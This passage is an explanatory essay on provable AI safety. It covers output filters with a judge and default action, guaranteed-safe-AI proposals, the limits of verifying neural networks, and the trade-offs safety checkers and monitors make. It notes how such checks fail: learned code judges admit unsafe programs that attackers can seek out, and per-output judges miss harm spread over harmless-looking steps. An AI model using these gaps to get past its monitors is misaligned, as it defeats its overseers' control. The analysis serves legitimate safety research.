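Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the constructive approach to AI. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and propose starting with a finite set of components proved to be aligned. If designers combine these only in ways that preserve alignment, they can build infinitely many different systems, all of them aligned.

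An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of calculations. If people already have a "judge", a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input, a computer could in principle use it to check the network's output on every possible input. For inputs L bits long, this would require 2^L checks, which would take far too long.

A more practical design runs the judge while the AI is in use and replaces any output the judge rejects with a default output that it accepts. The system then never produces an output that the judge would reject, whatever the network inside it does. For example, a network might estimate the probability that a picture shows a cat. A final step that changes any number below 0 to 0 and any number above 1 to 1 guarantees a valid probability, though not necessarily a correct one.

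Gumbau Mezquita used Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue against this proposal. But the filter's guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the machine, so one short proof covers machines of every size.

Halting matters because the judge needs an output to assess. An AI agent that runs a language model in a loop might never finish. Melo and colleagues propose either limiting the number of steps or giving the agent a penalty that grows over time until stopping is always its best option.

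The claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable goes too far. As Rice showed, some questions about all of a program's outputs are undecidable even if it always finishes, so the claim also requires a limit on the length of the inputs. In practice, the filter also needs an acceptable default for every situation. A driverless car may not have one, since stopping is usually safe but not on a railway crossing. A judge that looks at one output at a time can also miss harm from a series of innocent-looking steps.

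Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its harder problems

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues described a family of such proposals, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or only that a failure is sufficiently unlikely.

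A powerful AI could produce a program and a proof of its safety, and a small, well-understood checker could reject the program if the proof had a mistake, so nobody would have to trust the AI. Undecidability is no objection to this plan, because the AI can abandon any program it fails to prove safe. However, each of the plan's three parts has a problem that would remain even if every semantic property were decidable.

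There is no agreed specification of harm. The seL4 specification states what the kernel must do in response to each request, but nobody has written anything comparable for "do not manipulate people". Yao compares verifying an AI without such a specification to asking an auditor to certify that a company obeys "the law" without saying which country's. The paper calls safe machine learning a logical contradiction, on the grounds that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules, while safety requires the full list.

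A partial specification can be useful. A proof that an AI agent cannot send a hospital's records outside the hospital's network is worth having even if nobody has defined harm in general. But it doesn't rule out any other danger, and the harms that people fear most from advanced AI are among the hardest to define. A proof that a system meets its specification also can't show whether the specification itself is wrong.

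The world model may be even harder. Yampolskiy quotes a warning from Sanjit Seshia and colleagues that engineers may be unable even to list the features of the environment that matter, let alone model everything it might do. And a model that allows for too many possibilities produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless.

A proof that a car will always stop in time, for example, depends on figures for its brakes and the road's grip. Engineers can measure these and leave a margin for error. To prove that an email will do no harm, they would need a model of how its readers will react. Safety proofs therefore need bridging premises as much as impossibility arguments do, and Einstein's remark about geometry applies to both.

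The third problem is the difficulty of proving properties of large neural networks. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. They used their tool, Reluplex, to verify properties of networks with 300 neurons from an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually for narrow questions, such as whether small changes to the pixels of one picture can change its label. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and training does not structure them to make a proof easy, whereas the seL4 team wrote its code with proof in mind.

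NP-completeness doesn't rule out an efficient proof about a particular network, and designers sometimes don't need one. If they use a filter like the one Melo and colleagues describe, they have to verify only the filter. This makes the proof easier, but the guarantee then depends entirely on the specification and the world model, because the filter must detect harmful actions.

### What a checker has to give up

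It is still impossible for a checker to accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one if programs can perform any computation and run for any length of time. This holds even for a rule as simple as "never perform this forbidden operation".

Pérez-Acle showed that even a checker with unlimited time cannot approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones, so dropping the requirement that it always give an answer is not enough. Designers have to give up something else, and existing systems do so in several ways.

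| What the designer gives up | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting every safe program | The eBPF verifier in Linux, which admits small programs to the kernel only if it can prove them safe | It rejects some harmless programs |
| Rejecting every unsafe program | A trained model that judges whether code is safe | Some unsafe programs get through, and attackers can look for them |
| Judging the program before it runs | A monitor that blocks a forbidden operation when a program attempts it | The monitor must be able to recognise the operation |
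| Unlimited running time | Ethereum's limit on the computation in each transaction | Programs that need longer cannot finish |

For high-stakes uses the first option is often the best, though how many safe programs it rejects depends on the programs being checked. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small programming language. Methods that gave only proven verdicts determined whether 98.2% of them were safe, with no errors. A cruder rule, which admits a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it, rejects a larger share of safe programs as programs grow. In a complete survey of another set of simple machines, this rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with up to five.

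Every checker of this kind fails to certify some safe program that is not much longer than the checker. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety from that checker, performs the forbidden operation if it finds one, and otherwise does nothing. A checker that is never wrong cannot certify this program, so the program never performs the operation. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four checkers, and each was less than 1,000 characters longer than its checker. These programs have no practical use, so rejecting them does not matter. Rejecting useful programs does, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many a checker rejects.

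Duties, such as an AI's duty to help people, are harder to certify in general than bans on specific actions. Suppose a program must eventually answer every customer. Watching it can't confirm that it obeys, because there is always another customer, and can't confirm a breach either, because a late answer may still arrive. Pérez-Acle proves that no other method can confirm every case of obedience, or every breach, without mistakes.

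The wording of a rule can make certification easier. If a rule requires a program to publish a signed record before acting, the program's first few steps can show that it has complied, and nothing it does later can undo that. Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules for AI agents to require visible actions of this kind where they can, and to use a deadline, a monitor or a cautious checker for other requirements.
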